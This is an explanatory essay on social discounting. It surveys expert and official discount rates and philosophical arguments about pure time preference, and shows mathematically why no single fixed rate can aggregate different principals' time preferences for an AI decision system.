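Surveys of other economists help show how typical Stern and Nordhaus were. Weitzman had asked economists for a single discount rate. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts on each component of the discount rate separately, and on the rate they would recommend for long-term public projects.

| | Average | Median | Most common answer |
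|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| η | 1.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Growth, g | 1.7% | 1.6% | 2% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.3% | 2% | 2% |

The most common answer for δ was almost the same as Stern's, but a minority gave much higher figures, up to 8%, which pulled the average well above the median. Recommended discount rates ranged from 0% to 10%.

The experts agreed much more about which rates they could accept. Drupp and colleagues also asked each of them for a range of acceptable rates. More than three-quarters gave a range that included 2%, and 92% gave one that included some rate between 1% and 3%. Stern's 1.4% is within that interval, while Nordhaus's 5.5% is well above it. At 2%, 1,000 units a century from now count as 135 today, which is much closer to Stern's 247 than to Nordhaus's 4.

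Most of the experts did not get their recommendation from the simple Ramsey equation. Putting the average answers into the equation gives 3.4%, more than a percentage point above the average recommendation. Experts can depart from the equation because growth is uncertain, for example, or because goods such as a stable climate will become scarcer.

Agreement on a final rate can also hide disagreement about values. An economist with a δ of zero who expects 2% growth and one with a δ of 1% who expects 1% growth will both recommend 2% if η is 1. If they came to agree about growth, their recommendations would differ. With no growth, for example, the first would recommend 0% and the second 1%.

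*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) compares the economists' answers with philosophers' answers to similar questions. The median recommended discount rate was 2% in both groups, although philosophers have a reputation for rejecting discounting. This agreement may be enough to decide on one climate policy under today's forecasts. It is less useful to a system that must also decide about pensions, reservoirs and medical research, where growth and risk are different and each person's reasons for choosing 2% start to matter.

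### Official rates

Governments have to appraise projects even when experts disagree, so they publish a discount rate for their officials to use. Economists at the British Treasury helped Stern write the Review, but the Treasury did not adopt the Review's discount rate. The Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, has used 3.5% since 2003. Its version of the Ramsey equation has 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for the risk of catastrophe, an η of 1 and growth of 2%. The rate falls in steps for effects more than 30 years away, so 1,000 units a century from now count as about 51 today. The 3.5% rate has stayed in place through several changes of government, although the Treasury announced a review of it in 2025.

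American practice has been less stable. The president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues Circular A-4, the guidance for federal agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of new regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies were supposed to do the calculation twice, once at 7%, the estimated pre-tax return on private capital, and once at 3%, based on government bond yields. Agencies could also add a calculation at a lower rate when a regulation would affect later generations.

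In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both rates with a default of 2%. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the rate would fall gradually to 1.1% for the most distant effects, and OMB would update it every three years as the economy changed. The new default owed little to Stern's ethics. OMB again used a descriptive method based on government bond yields, and because those yields had fallen since 2003, the result was not far above Stern's rate.

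According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025. President Trump had ordered a return to the 2003 version. Experts objected that the order bypassed steps the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act requires, the research group EDGI reports in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

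The 2003 version, with its discount rates of 3% and 7%, is still the guidance for regulations in 2026. The appendix that OMB (2023) issued with the revised circular was due for its first update this year, but it lapsed with the rest of the revision. OMB (2026) published new discount rates in March for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, but according to the accompanying memorandum, they do not apply to regulatory analysis.

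At a constant discount rate of 2%, a benefit of 1,000 units a century from now counts as 135 today. At 3% it counts as 50, and at 7% as less than 1. The declining rates in the 2023 circular would have made it count for more than 135. An AI system that took its discount rate from the circular would have cut the weight it gave to such a benefit by more than half in February 2025, although neither the facts about the future nor people's values had changed.

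## Whether anyone may discount other people's welfare

US agencies went back to discount rates of 3% and 7% in 2025, and many of the people whose interests then counted for less were children or not yet born. Karl, who discounts at 5%, can neglect his own old age and bear the consequences himself, but other people bear them when he applies the same rate to a reservoir that will serve a town in 100 years. Surveys and markets can show that Karl has this preference, but not whether he is entitled to act on it.

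### The case for treating all dates alike

Nearly all the philosophers who have written about pure time preference think it is wrong to apply it to other people. Their argument has four steps:

1. A given amount of wellbeing is worth as much to the person who has it whenever that person lives.
2. A public decision should give equal weight to equal amounts of wellbeing, unless the people concerned differ in some way that matters morally.
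3. The date at which someone lives does not in itself matter morally.
4. Public decisions should therefore use a δ of zero.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that, from a universal point of view, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". A toothache in 2126 will hurt as much as one today, even though it is harder to imagine now. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of imagination.

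The principle that everyone's welfare should count equally is an old one in ethics. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, calls it universalizability, meaning that a moral judgement may distinguish between people only by properties that matter morally, as a disinterested spectator would. Nordhaus blamed Stern's use of this view on the British utilitarian tradition. But Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, points out that John Rawls, probably the twentieth century's best-known critic of utilitarianism, also rejected pure time preference.

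Most of the dispute is about whether dates matter in themselves. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit concluded that the usual reasons for discounting each concern something only roughly correlated with time. Later effects are often less certain, later people are often richer, and compensating them can be cheaper. If a policy will injure a child in 20 years and fair compensation is $100,000, then about $38,000 invested today at 5% will cover it. But if nobody is going to pay the compensation, the lower cost is no reason to care less about the injury. Parfit therefore wanted planners to count each of these factors separately. Nobody proposes to discount people's welfare by some percentage per yard, even though distance also correlates with many things that matter, such as family ties and citizenship.

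Mogensen reports a further objection from the philosopher John Broome. In practice, the discount on a person's wellbeing depends on when the planner is deciding, so the same planner's earlier and later judgements can predictably conflict. A constant rate prevents such conflicts only if the planner also gives past people more weight than present people. At 1%, someone who lived in 1926 would count for 2.7 times as much as someone equally happy today, which few people believe. A planner who discounts the past instead will give people in 2026 more weight than people in 2126 when deciding in 2026, and less when deciding in 2126.

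Mogensen replies that consistency is required only within a single mind. Two people who disagree are not being inconsistent, and successive generations are different people with different loyalties. This is a good answer for a society, but it is less convincing for a single institution or AI system that stays in charge for the whole century.

### Small rates over long periods

Discount rates that look modest over a lifetime have extreme effects over centuries. The table shows how many people at each later date count for as much as one person today when the discount is compounded yearly.

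| Rate of pure time preference | In 100 years | In 500 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Ines) | 2.7 | 145 | 21,000 |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus in 2007) | 4.4 | 1,710 | 2.9 million |
| 5% (Karl) | 132 | 39 billion | more than a billion trillion |

At Karl's rate, one person today counts for more than a population several times the world's present size living 500 years from now. Parfit says that at 5%, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The correct figure is nearer 300 million, and reaching a billion takes about 425 years, but this correction hardly makes the rate easier to defend.

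Discounting for the risk of extinction differs from pure time preference, although the arithmetic can look the same. At Stern's figure of a 0.1% risk each year, there is about a 90% chance that anyone will be alive in a century to enjoy a benefit. A planner with no pure time preference should therefore still multiply the benefit by 0.9. As Parfit says of predicted deaths, they matter fully if they occur and not at all if they don't.

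The difference matters when a policy changes the risk. Suppose that humanity faces a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, so that it can expect to last 1,000 years, and that total wellbeing is the same in every year it survives. A programme that permanently halved the risk would raise the expected duration to 2,000 years. For a planner with a δ of zero, this would double the expected value of the future. That value is proportional to 1/(risk + δ), so with a δ of 1%, halving the risk would raise it by less than 5%. A planner who had entered the 0.1% as a fixed discount rate instead of a risk would calculate no benefit.

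### How much a zero rate asks of the present

Ramsey admitted that his theory implied far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. In his illustration, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300.

Arrow saw this kind of result as a reason to reject the zero rate. He imagined an investment open only to the present generation that would pay a small amount to every later generation forever. If δ is zero and the world never ends, infinitely many small gains outweigh any finite loss, so however much the present generation sacrificed, it ought to sacrifice more.

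A risk of extinction makes the expected benefit of investing finite, but the sacrifice required of the present generation can still be very large. If the investment returns 4% a year and the yearly risk is 0.1%, each unit invested brings later people 40 units in expectation. The present generation should then keep investing until a unit is worth 40 times as much to it as to later people. With an η of 2, this happens only when its consumption has fallen by about 84%.

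In a more realistic case, every generation has the same opportunity to invest. The formula Dasgupta used against Stern gives the best share of income to save in this case. When δ is zero, that share is 1/η. Arrow, who thought η was 1.5 or less, concluded that people would have to save at least two-thirds of their income. He called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and tentatively proposed a δ of about 1%. The table applies the same formula with a return of 4%.

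| η | Share saved, δ = 0 | Share saved, δ = 1% | Share saved, δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 38% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% | 17% |
| 4 | 25% | 19% | 13% |

Arrow's remedy does not help much, since with an η of 1.5 and a δ of 1% people would still have to save half of their income. Doubling η to 3 reduces the required saving rate more, without giving anyone's wellbeing less weight, because it limits how much a poorer generation should give up for a richer one. Taking account of Smith's point about diminishing returns to capital lowers the rate further.

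A high η reduces how much people today must sacrifice for richer future generations, but an η of 3 also implies enormous transfers from rich to poor today. Someone who believes in impartiality may welcome those transfers, but cannot appeal to a high η only when the rich people live in the future. A high η also reduces the sacrifice only while incomes are growing.

Parfit's answer does not depend on η. If planners discount because they believe no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount, they should cap the sacrifice and leave the weights on people's welfare unchanged. Suppose that for the same cost a government can prevent either 1,000 deaths in 50 years or 10,000 deaths in 200 years. At a 2% discount rate, the 1,000 deaths count as 372 today and the 10,000 as only 191. A government that adopted this rate to protect the present generation would let ten times as many people die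 without reducing the sacrifice of anyone alive now.

### Favouring oneself and one's descendants

Arrow also argued, without relying on saving rates, that a generation could have agent-relative reasons to favour itself. These are reasons that depend on who is acting and how that person is related to those affected. Most people think, for example, that a parent may spend money on a child's piano lessons even when the money would do more good elsewhere. Arrow accepted that impartial morality requires equal treatment of all generations, but denied that people must always comply with it fully.

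On this view, each generation gives full weight to its own wellbeing and the same smaller weight to that of every later generation. This is the quasi-hyperbolic formula from the first section with β below 1 and d equal to 1. If β is 0.5, the present generation may save 100 of its own members rather than 150 people a century from now. But it should save 150 people two centuries from now rather than 100 people one century from now, because both groups get the same weight.

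Each generation will want to favour itself, and none can bind the next. Arrow treats this as a game between generations and says that the resulting path of saving is roughly what a constant discount rate would produce. He takes this as a foundation for a positive δ. Arrow's result works better as a prediction of how much people will save than as advice to a planner. In this model, no generation alive before 2126 has a reason to prefer people in 2126 to people in 2226, so a planner who used a constant rate to choose between them today would be applying a preference that the present generation does not hold.

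Family ties might give people a reason to discount the welfare of later generations. The next generation consists of the present generation's children and the one after that of its grandchildren, and people usually care less about more distant relatives. Stern called this the only ethical argument for a positive δ that has some traction, and Mogensen took the title of his paper from that remark.

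Parfit thought that a discount for kinship should level off, since it is hard to see why the fifteenth generation should matter more than the sixteenth. He also thought it should not apply to serious harms. A government that expected nuclear tests to kill several people could not justify moving the tests to the Indian Ocean on the grounds that the victims would be foreigners.

Mogensen accepts that the discount must level off. On harm, he replies that relationships do make a difference, since it may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five strangers towards one, but not if the one is your own child. This example shows that kinship can strengthen the duty not to harm someone. It is much weaker evidence that people may harm strangers to benefit their relatives, which is closer to what a government does when it allows high emissions for the sake of present consumption. Mogensen adds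 that the non-identity problem makes it unclear whether a climate policy harms later people at all, but this reply faces the same difficulties as the non-identity problem itself.

Another problem is that most people in the future will not be descended from any particular person alive today. When someone in Norway chooses between helping poor people in Bangladesh now and helping those people's great-grandchildren, both groups are strangers, so kinship gives no reason to prefer either.

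Mogensen's solution is to ask what humanity as a whole may do. In his example, two mothers working together can save two of three drowning people, who are the first mother's son, the second mother's daughter, and a stranger; neither mother can save anyone alone. The first mother has no reason of her own to prefer that the daughter, rather than the stranger, be saved along with her son. Together, though, the mothers have most reason to save their two children. Similarly, everyone alive today, acting jointly on climate change or the risks of AI, might have reason to put the next generation first because it consists of their children. The argument depends on whether "the world community" can have reasons in the way a person does, which Mogensen leaves open.

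Even if the argument succeeds, it allows far less discounting than economists usually propose. Kinship is a reason to give relatives extra weight, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. A rate of 1.5% over 500 years is therefore acceptable only to someone who values one of their own people above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that a descendant's weight should never fall below 1/500. It would fall below that limit after about 127 years at Karl's rate and about 625 years at Ines's.

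The worry about sacrifice also remains with a minimum of 1/500. If later generations are as large as the present one, 500 of them together will count for at least as much as everyone now alive. At 25 years each, 500 generations take 12,500 years, which is short compared with how long humanity could last.

Finally, much of this partiality is optional. Mogensen thinks people must favour close relatives somewhat and may favour them much more than that, but are never required to put themselves before their descendants. A planner cannot assume that people want to be as partial as they are permitted to be.

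### Whether nearness in time matters in itself

Lloyd (2021) argues in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* that being close in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save people's lives. This is a bolder position than Arrow's or Mogensen's. Beard and Kaczmarek also argue that moral concern should decline with time, partly because of special duties.

Lloyd imagines someone who is locked in a bunker for life with two missile launchers and can disable only one. The first missile will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the second will kill 6,000 people in 70 years. Many people Lloyd asked thought she should stop the first.

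The case supports only a small discount, because a rate of 0.26% a year makes 6,000 deaths 70 years from now count as 5,000 today. People may also doubt that the second missile is certain to kill. If the chance that somebody will evacuate the second town is above one in six, stopping the first missile saves more lives in expectation, even without time preference.

Survey answers are also mixed. Lloyd discusses a 2003 study by Shane Frederick in which 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution 100 years from now was as bad as one next year. Yet the median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives 100 years from now to match one that saved 100 this year, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2%. Lloyd suggests that both answers can be right, because two deaths may be equally bad even if the duty to prevent the earlier one is stronger. Similarly, a parent can have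 a stronger duty to save their own child while admitting that a stranger's death would be just as bad.

Lloyd argues that people who are close in time share more possible responsibilities because they can influence more of the same events. Someone acting today and someone alive next week can both influence almost everything that happens after next week, but someone living 70 years from now cannot influence the decades before then. Lloyd thinks the relationship between people who are close in time could therefore create special obligations, as friendship does.

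It is not obvious why sharing responsibilities should have that effect when the people never meet or cooperate. The explanation also applies only to people who can have duties, and Lloyd accepts that it gives no reason to favour beings who are closer in time but lack moral agency. These presumably include the babies in the first town, but few people who want to stop the first missile would leave the babies out of their reasoning.

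Lloyd agrees with Parfit and Mogensen that the weight given to future people's welfare must level off above zero, since everyone has some duty to save strangers. Otherwise, saving one person today would matter more than saving a billion people far enough in the future. None of these defences of partiality therefore supports a constant δ over centuries.

### The democratic argument

Even if the impartial view is correct, most voters may disagree with it. In 1963 the economist Stephen Marglin argued that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of people alive at the time. *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* describes a common form of the argument, in which a government should discount the future as its citizens do in their private decisions, because democratic ideals require it to follow their preferences.

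The inference from private decisions to public ones is weak, and Marglin did not make it. Arrow says that Marglin, Amartya Sen and others treated later people's welfare as something citizens care about jointly. Suppose each of a town's 1,000 residents values a unit consumed by a neighbour at 0.2 of a unit of their own, and a unit consumed by someone in the next century at 0.1. An investment turns each unit given up now into 3 units for people in the next century. A resident who invests alone loses 1 unit and gains the equivalent of only 0.3, so nobody invests. If everyone has to invest a unit, each resident loses the equivalent of about 201 units, mostly through concern for neighbours, and gains the equivalent of 300. Every resident would vote for the compulsory scheme, although a researcher who studied their savings would conclude that they cared little about the next century.

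Real voters also seem to separate their own patience from how policy should treat the future. Lloyd cites one survey in which people who were more impatient about their own money were less inclined to discount the future in public policy, and another in which private patience was unrelated to support for policies that help the future. A government that wants to follow its citizens therefore has to ask them about policy rather than just copy how they save.

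Even a clear majority for discounting would not show that discounting is right. Parfit compares such a majority to one that wants to wage an aggressive war and cares nothing for the foreigners it will kill. Its votes may influence what the government does, but they do not make the foreigners' deaths matter less.

Like those foreigners, future people bear the consequences and have no vote. Majority rule is easiest to justify when everyone affected has an equal say and the losers can try again at the next election. People born in 2100 cannot reverse a decision that flooded their town in 2080. Arrow makes the related point that climate policy cannot be a contract between generations, because only one of them is present when the decision is made.

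A person's preferences also have authority over their own life, but not over other people's. Karl may spend his pension early because it is his, but his wish to spend early does not determine how much the welfare of people in 2126 matters, just as his opinion of his neighbours does not determine how much their pain matters. For the same reason, Ines's concern for future people is not what makes them matter. They matter because of their own interests, and would still matter if nobody alive cared about them. Ines is free to give them things that belong to her.

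The best reply is that a decision can be legitimate and binding because of how people reached it, even when it is mistaken. Voters may be wrong about δ, but somebody has to decide, and officials and engineers don't gain a mandate to speak for future people just because future people can't vote. Present citizens pay the taxes, and they have reason to object if an unelected planner spends their money according to a moral theory they reject.

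This is a strong argument about who should decide, but it does not establish what voters should choose or show that they would choose to discount. Arrow notes that the rules for nuclear waste require a very small chance of leakage over 10,000 years, which makes sense only with almost no discounting. Legitimacy also does not normally entitle a majority to do whatever it likes to people who cannot vote. Democracies protect children and foreigners by law, and they could protect future people the same way.

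### What a system should do with its principals' rates

On the private-decisions version of the democratic argument, an AI system should apply its principals' discount rates to everyone a decision affects. On Ramsey's view, it should correct those rates to zero, even for the principals' own lives, because weakness of imagination also distorts people's plans for themselves. The system could instead apply the principals' rates only to effects on the principals and treat everyone else impartially.

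The economist Tyler Cowen offers some support for this last approach in *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (Marginal Revolution, 2019). He compares time preference to a basketball fan's wish that the Knicks win the title in 2022 and not in 2030. The wish may be irrational, but if satisfying people's preferences matters, it has to be given some weight. This defence works within one person's life, where the same person has the preference and bears the loss, but not between generations.

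The choice can matter more than the principals' discount rates. Suppose a project brings 10 units of wellbeing a year for a century, to the principal for the first 40 years and to other people for the next 60.

| How the system uses the principal's rate | Value if the principal is Ines | Value if the principal is Karl |
|---|---|---|
| For everyone | 632 | 199 |
| Only for the principal's own benefits | 930 | 773 |
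| Not at all | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The project is worth three times as much at Ines's discount rate as at Karl's if the rates apply to everyone's benefits, but the difference shrinks to a fifth if each rate applies only to that principal's own benefits. Much of the apparent conflict between patient and impatient principals is about other people's benefits, over which neither has special authority.

Under the rule in the middle row, Karl's own wellbeing in year 39 has a weight of 0.14, while a stranger's in year 41 has a weight of 1. A system that followed this rule would neglect Karl in old age for the sake of people who came just after him. It can avoid this problem by giving each person's life the same total weight it would have without discounting, and using Karl's rate only to decide how to spread that weight over his own years.

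If Arrow or Mogensen is right, a system may also give later people somewhat less weight than it gives its principals, as long as that weight does not fall below a minimum. But the system has no children and belongs to no generation, so it can use this permission only on its principals' behalf. It would need evidence that they wanted to favour themselves or their descendants, and a high discount rate for money does not show that.

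In the reservoir example, releasing the water gives 100 units now and storing it gives 1,000 units in a century, or about 905 after allowing for extinction risk. Neither Ines nor Karl will be alive then, so an impartial system would recommend storage whatever their discount rates. If an elected council with authority over the reservoir votes to release the water anyway, the system should tell it what people in the next century will lose and then, within the law, carry out the decision. A company that runs such a system for paying customers has no comparable mandate, and it doesn't gain one because its customers are impatient about their own money.

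## Why no single fixed rate can represent everyone

An impartial system can set aside its principals' discount rates when a decision mostly affects strangers in the next century. If the principals themselves will live with the result, there is a stronger case for counting their rates, and the system has to combine them. Theorems on this subject usually assume that people live forever. Suppose that Ines and Karl do, and that each benefit from the reservoir is worth the same to both of them in the year it arrives.

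A natural way to combine their preferences is to add up each person's discounted wellbeing, with equal weights. For a shared benefit, this amounts to averaging their discount factors:

A(t) = ½ (e^(−0.01t) + e^(−0.05t)).

The table compares this average with a fixed rate of 3%, the mean of the two rates. The effective rate is the constant rate that would produce the same weight over the whole delay. The last column gives the rate for one further year of delay.

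| Delay | 1,000 units at a fixed 3% | 1,000 units at the average factor | Effective rate | Rate for one more year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 50 years | 223 | 344 | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 100 years | 50 | 187 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 200 years | 2.5 | 68 | 1.3% | 1.0% |

No fixed rate matches the average in every year. A rate of 2.1% matches it at 50 years but gives too much weight to earlier benefits and too little to later ones. The effective rate falls over time because Karl gives distant benefits so little weight that he hardly affects the average. Ines supplies 88% of the average weight at 50 years and 98% at 100. The same arithmetic gave her nearly all of the income when the two of them divided it. Here they have nothing to divide, so it gives her more influence over distant years.

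### Gamma discounting

*Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) applied this kind of averaging to the opinions of 2,160 economists. Weitzman asked them what inflation-adjusted interest rate they would use to discount the costs and benefits of limiting climate change. The mean answer was 3.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points, and the most common was 2%. Answers ranged from −3% to 27%.

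The answers roughly followed a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail of high values. If rates have this distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average discount factor is

A(t) = (1 + σ²t/μ)^(−μ²/σ²),

and the group's rate at date t, meaning the speed at which A is then falling, is

R(t) = μ / (1 + σ²t/μ).

If the economists all agreed, σ would be zero and the rate would stay at μ forever. With their actual answers, the rate falls from 4.0% today to 2.6% in year 25, 1.9% in year 50, 1.2% in year 100 and 0.7% in year 200. A benefit of 1,000 units a century from now then counts as 122 today, compared with 19 at a constant 3.96%. The decline comes entirely from the economists' disagreement, since each of them may believe in a constant rate. The later survey by Drupp and colleagues found an average of 2.3%, so the same method would now start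 from a lower rate.

How to interpret the averaging depends on what the economists disagreed about. Weitzman asked them about the consumption discount rate, which mixes values with forecasts of growth. If their answers are forecasts of one true interest rate, asking more experts should narrow the uncertainty, and the group's rate should decline slowly or hardly at all. If they are value judgements, asking more people does not reduce the disagreement.

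Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, lists Britain, France and Norway among the governments that use the method, but shows that no standard form of social preference supports it in general when the uncertainty is about future interest rates. That objection does not affect the average for Ines and Karl, which follows from adding up their wellbeing.

Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, extended the idea from economists to 79,273 people in the Global Preference Survey. They converted each person's scores for patience and risk into a δ and an η, and calculated the damage from a ton of carbon at those values. The damage was $5.40 for someone with average preferences, but the individual figures averaged $30.50, or 5.6 times as much.

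A minority with very low discount rates accounts for most of that difference. The median figure was only $7, and about 77% of people had a figure below the average. Dong and colleagues write of a "dictatorship of the patient" in the very long run. The exact multiple is unreliable, because a survey about one-year delays cannot measure anyone's δ to within a percentage point. Dong and colleagues had to stretch the scores to fit the range of economists' answers, and other assumptions produced multiples from 2.7 to 195. Some of the difference also comes from η rather than patience.

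### Projects approved now and cancelled later

A declining rate creates a problem when the group revisits its decision. Suppose a town can spend 100 units in year 50 to gain 102 units in year 51. At the average of Ines's and Karl's discount factors, the cost counts as 34.4 units today and the gain as 34.6, so the group approves the project. This matches the table, where the group discounts that year at 1.5%, less than the project's 2% return.

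In year 50 the system adds up the two people's preferences again, with equal weights. The cost is now immediate and counts as 100. The gain is a year away and counts as 99.0, because the group's rate for the coming year is back at 3%. The group therefore cancels a project it approved 50 years earlier, although Ines still favours it and Karl still opposes it.

Jackson and Yariv (2011) give a shorter example in *Collective Dynamic Choice*. Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. Their household chooses between 10 units of wellbeing for each of them today and 15 units each tomorrow. The immediate option is worth 20 in total and the delayed one 19.5, so the household chooses the immediate option. If both options are a day further away, the totals are 13 and 13.35, and the household prefers to wait.

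Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum is present-biased if at least two people with different discount factors have positive weight and everyone gets the same wellbeing from a given outcome. In a large population whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average factor after t periods is 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic formula from the first section with k = 1. Researchers who fit a single curve to many people's answers may therefore find present bias even if each person discounts at a constant rate.

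### A hotel that never expands

The damage from recalculation can go beyond one cancelled project. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, imagine an AI agent managing a hotel that earns its two owners, Alice and Bob, $3 million each a year. The agent can expand the hotel once, in any year. In the year it does so, each owner pays $1 million and earns nothing, and from the next year each earns $6 million a year. Alice's yearly discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

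An immediate expansion is worth $2 million to Alice and costs Bob $2.5 million, in present value. Each year of waiting multiplies Alice's gain by 2/3 and Bob's loss by 1/3. Because the loss shrinks faster than the gain, waiting raises their combined value at first but eventually lowers it. The table gives present values in millions of dollars.

| When the hotel expands | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
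| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After 1 year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After 2 years | 9.89 | 4.22 | **14.11** |
| After 3 years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best plan is to wait two years and then expand. An agent with one fixed discount factor will never choose this plan, because expansion is worthwhile immediately if its factor is above 4/7 and never worthwhile if its factor is below 4/7. The owners' factors average 1/2, so an agent using the average would never expand the hotel.

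An agent that adds up the owners' preferences can find the right plan and still fail to carry it out. Suppose it recalculates every year with equal weights. After a year, the hotel, the owners and the weights are unchanged, so the agent again plans to wait two more years. This repeats every year, so the hotel never expands and the owners get 13.50, less than they would have got from expanding after any wait of a year or more.

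The agent has to remember how long it has already waited and stick to the original plan. Programming it to predict its own recalculations would not help. Immediate expansion has the lowest total in the table, so waiting looks better whatever the agent expects to do later.

The best result therefore requires memory. Bahmani and colleagues also consider agents that respond only to the current state, as agents in reinforcement learning often do. Such an agent can expand with a probability of one-quarter each year, which gives an expected total of 13.67. This is better than expanding at once or never, but worse than waiting two years to expand.

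Considering only memoryless strategies does not make the calculation easier either. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether any such strategy reaches a given total is NP-hard, even with only two principals who receive identical rewards. This means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

If the agent can count steps, the problem becomes tractable. The most patient principal's preferences eventually outweigh everyone else's, so an algorithm can start with the best strategy for that person, using the others' preferences to break ties. It then finds how many early steps might justify departing from this strategy and works backwards through them. In the hotel example, the agent departs from Alice's preferred strategy for two years and follows it from then on. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem unless some discount factors are nearly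 equal. In one family of examples, the algorithm must examine 762 steps when the factors are 10/19 and 11/21, and about 120,000 when they are 100/199 and 101/201. Ines's and Karl's yearly factors, 0.990 and 0.951, are far enough apart to avoid this problem.

### The impossibility theorems

Jackson and Yariv prove that no rule, including adding up wellbeing, can give a group a fixed rate that reflects everyone's preferences. When people share the same outcomes but have different constant discount rates, no rule can at once respect unanimous preferences, take account of more than one person and rank plans as a single person with a constant rate would.

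A change to the reservoir's release plan shows why no single fixed rate can represent everyone. The change would provide 100 more units of benefit now, 1,000 fewer in year 50 and 1,500 more in year 100.

| | Now | Year 50 | Year 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines (1%) | +100 | −607 | +552 | **+45** |
| Karl (5%) | +100 | −82 | +10 | **+28** |
| A fixed rate of 3% | +100 | −223 | +75 | **−48** |

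Both people want the change. Karl likes the extra benefit now and hardly cares about the loss in year 50. For Ines, the gain in year 100 makes up for most of that loss, and the gain now more than makes up for the rest. A system with a fixed rate of 3% would reject the change even though everyone it serves wants it.

This example rules out every fixed rate between about 1.2% and 4.2%, and similar examples with other amounts rule out the remaining rates between 1% and 5%. Rates outside that range sometimes go against what both people want. At 6%, the system would sometimes not wait for a benefit that both people think is worth waiting for, and at 0.5% it would sometimes wait when neither wants to.

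The only fixed rates left are 1% and 5%. A system that discounts at 1% ranks every plan as Ines does, and Karl has no influence. Economists call this dictatorship. The system passes the other tests because Ines's preferences are already consistent and she prefers any plan that everyone prefers. If people also differ in what they enjoy, the system must measure wellbeing by the tastes of those whose discount rate it uses. The argument holds only when there are at least three dates. When outcomes occur at only two dates and everyone has the same tastes, the average discount factor works.

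Stéphane Zuber had already proved related results for cases where each person can have a separate stream of consumption. *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?* (2011) shows that stationarity and the Pareto principle are compatible only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. Zuber's companion paper, *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), adds that a rule can respect unanimity, be time consistent and ignore the past only if each person's wellbeing adds up over time and the group ranks options by a weighted sum of the individual totals.

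Pitis proves a version for AI agents, which covers uncertain outcomes. It sets four requirements:

- Each person's ranking of uncertain prospects, and the group's, satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility.
- Each person and the group are time consistent.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.
- The rule works for any combination of individual preferences, and each person's preferences can affect the result.

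Pitis also assumes that the value of what comes next depends on the current state and not on how the agent got there. Reinforcement learning researchers usually assume the same about rewards. Pitis states in Theorem 4 that no rule can meet all of these requirements.

The proof evaluates the same comparison in two ways. Take two plans that begin with the same action, so that their immediate rewards cancel out. From the next step onward, the first plan is better than the second by D₁ for Ines and by D₂ for Karl (either number can be negative). A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the group's valuation is a weighted sum of the individual ones, with weights w₁ and w₂. The system can discount each person's difference at that person's own factor and then add:

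w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.

Or it can add the differences first and then apply the group's factor, γ:

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

The two results must be equal for every pair of plans. If Karl is indifferent between the plans, D₂ is zero and the results agree only if γ equals γ₁, Ines's factor. If Ines is indifferent, they agree only if γ equals γ₂, Karl's factor. The group's yearly factor would therefore have to be both 0.990 and 0.951. Dictatorship is again the exception, because the second condition disappears if Karl's weight is zero, but Pitis's last requirement excludes that case.

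### What giving up each requirement would cost

Dictatorship is less sinister than it sounds, because any member can be the dictator under these theorems. If a group voted on a rate and adopted the median member's, that member would still be a dictator under Jackson and Yariv's theorem. The main drawback is that the system ignores how much everyone else gains or loses. In the hotel example, adopting Alice's discount factor gives a total of 13.00 and adopting Bob's gives 13.50, compared with 14.11 for the best plan.

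Giving up the Pareto principle would let the system keep its 3% rate, but it would then have to refuse changes that all its principals want. In *Social discount rate*, Hayashi and Lombardi (2020) argue for a weaker version of the principle because education and social circumstances shape patience, so people are not fully responsible for their discount rates. Under their version, the group must follow a unanimous preference only if every member gains when judged at every member's rate.

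The 3% rate still fails under this weaker principle. Ines and Karl benefit equally from the reservoir in any given year, and the proposed change to its release plan has a positive total at both of their rates, so the group must still accept it. Hayashi and Lombardi find that the group's rate must still be the rate of one of its members, although everyone's tastes can now count.

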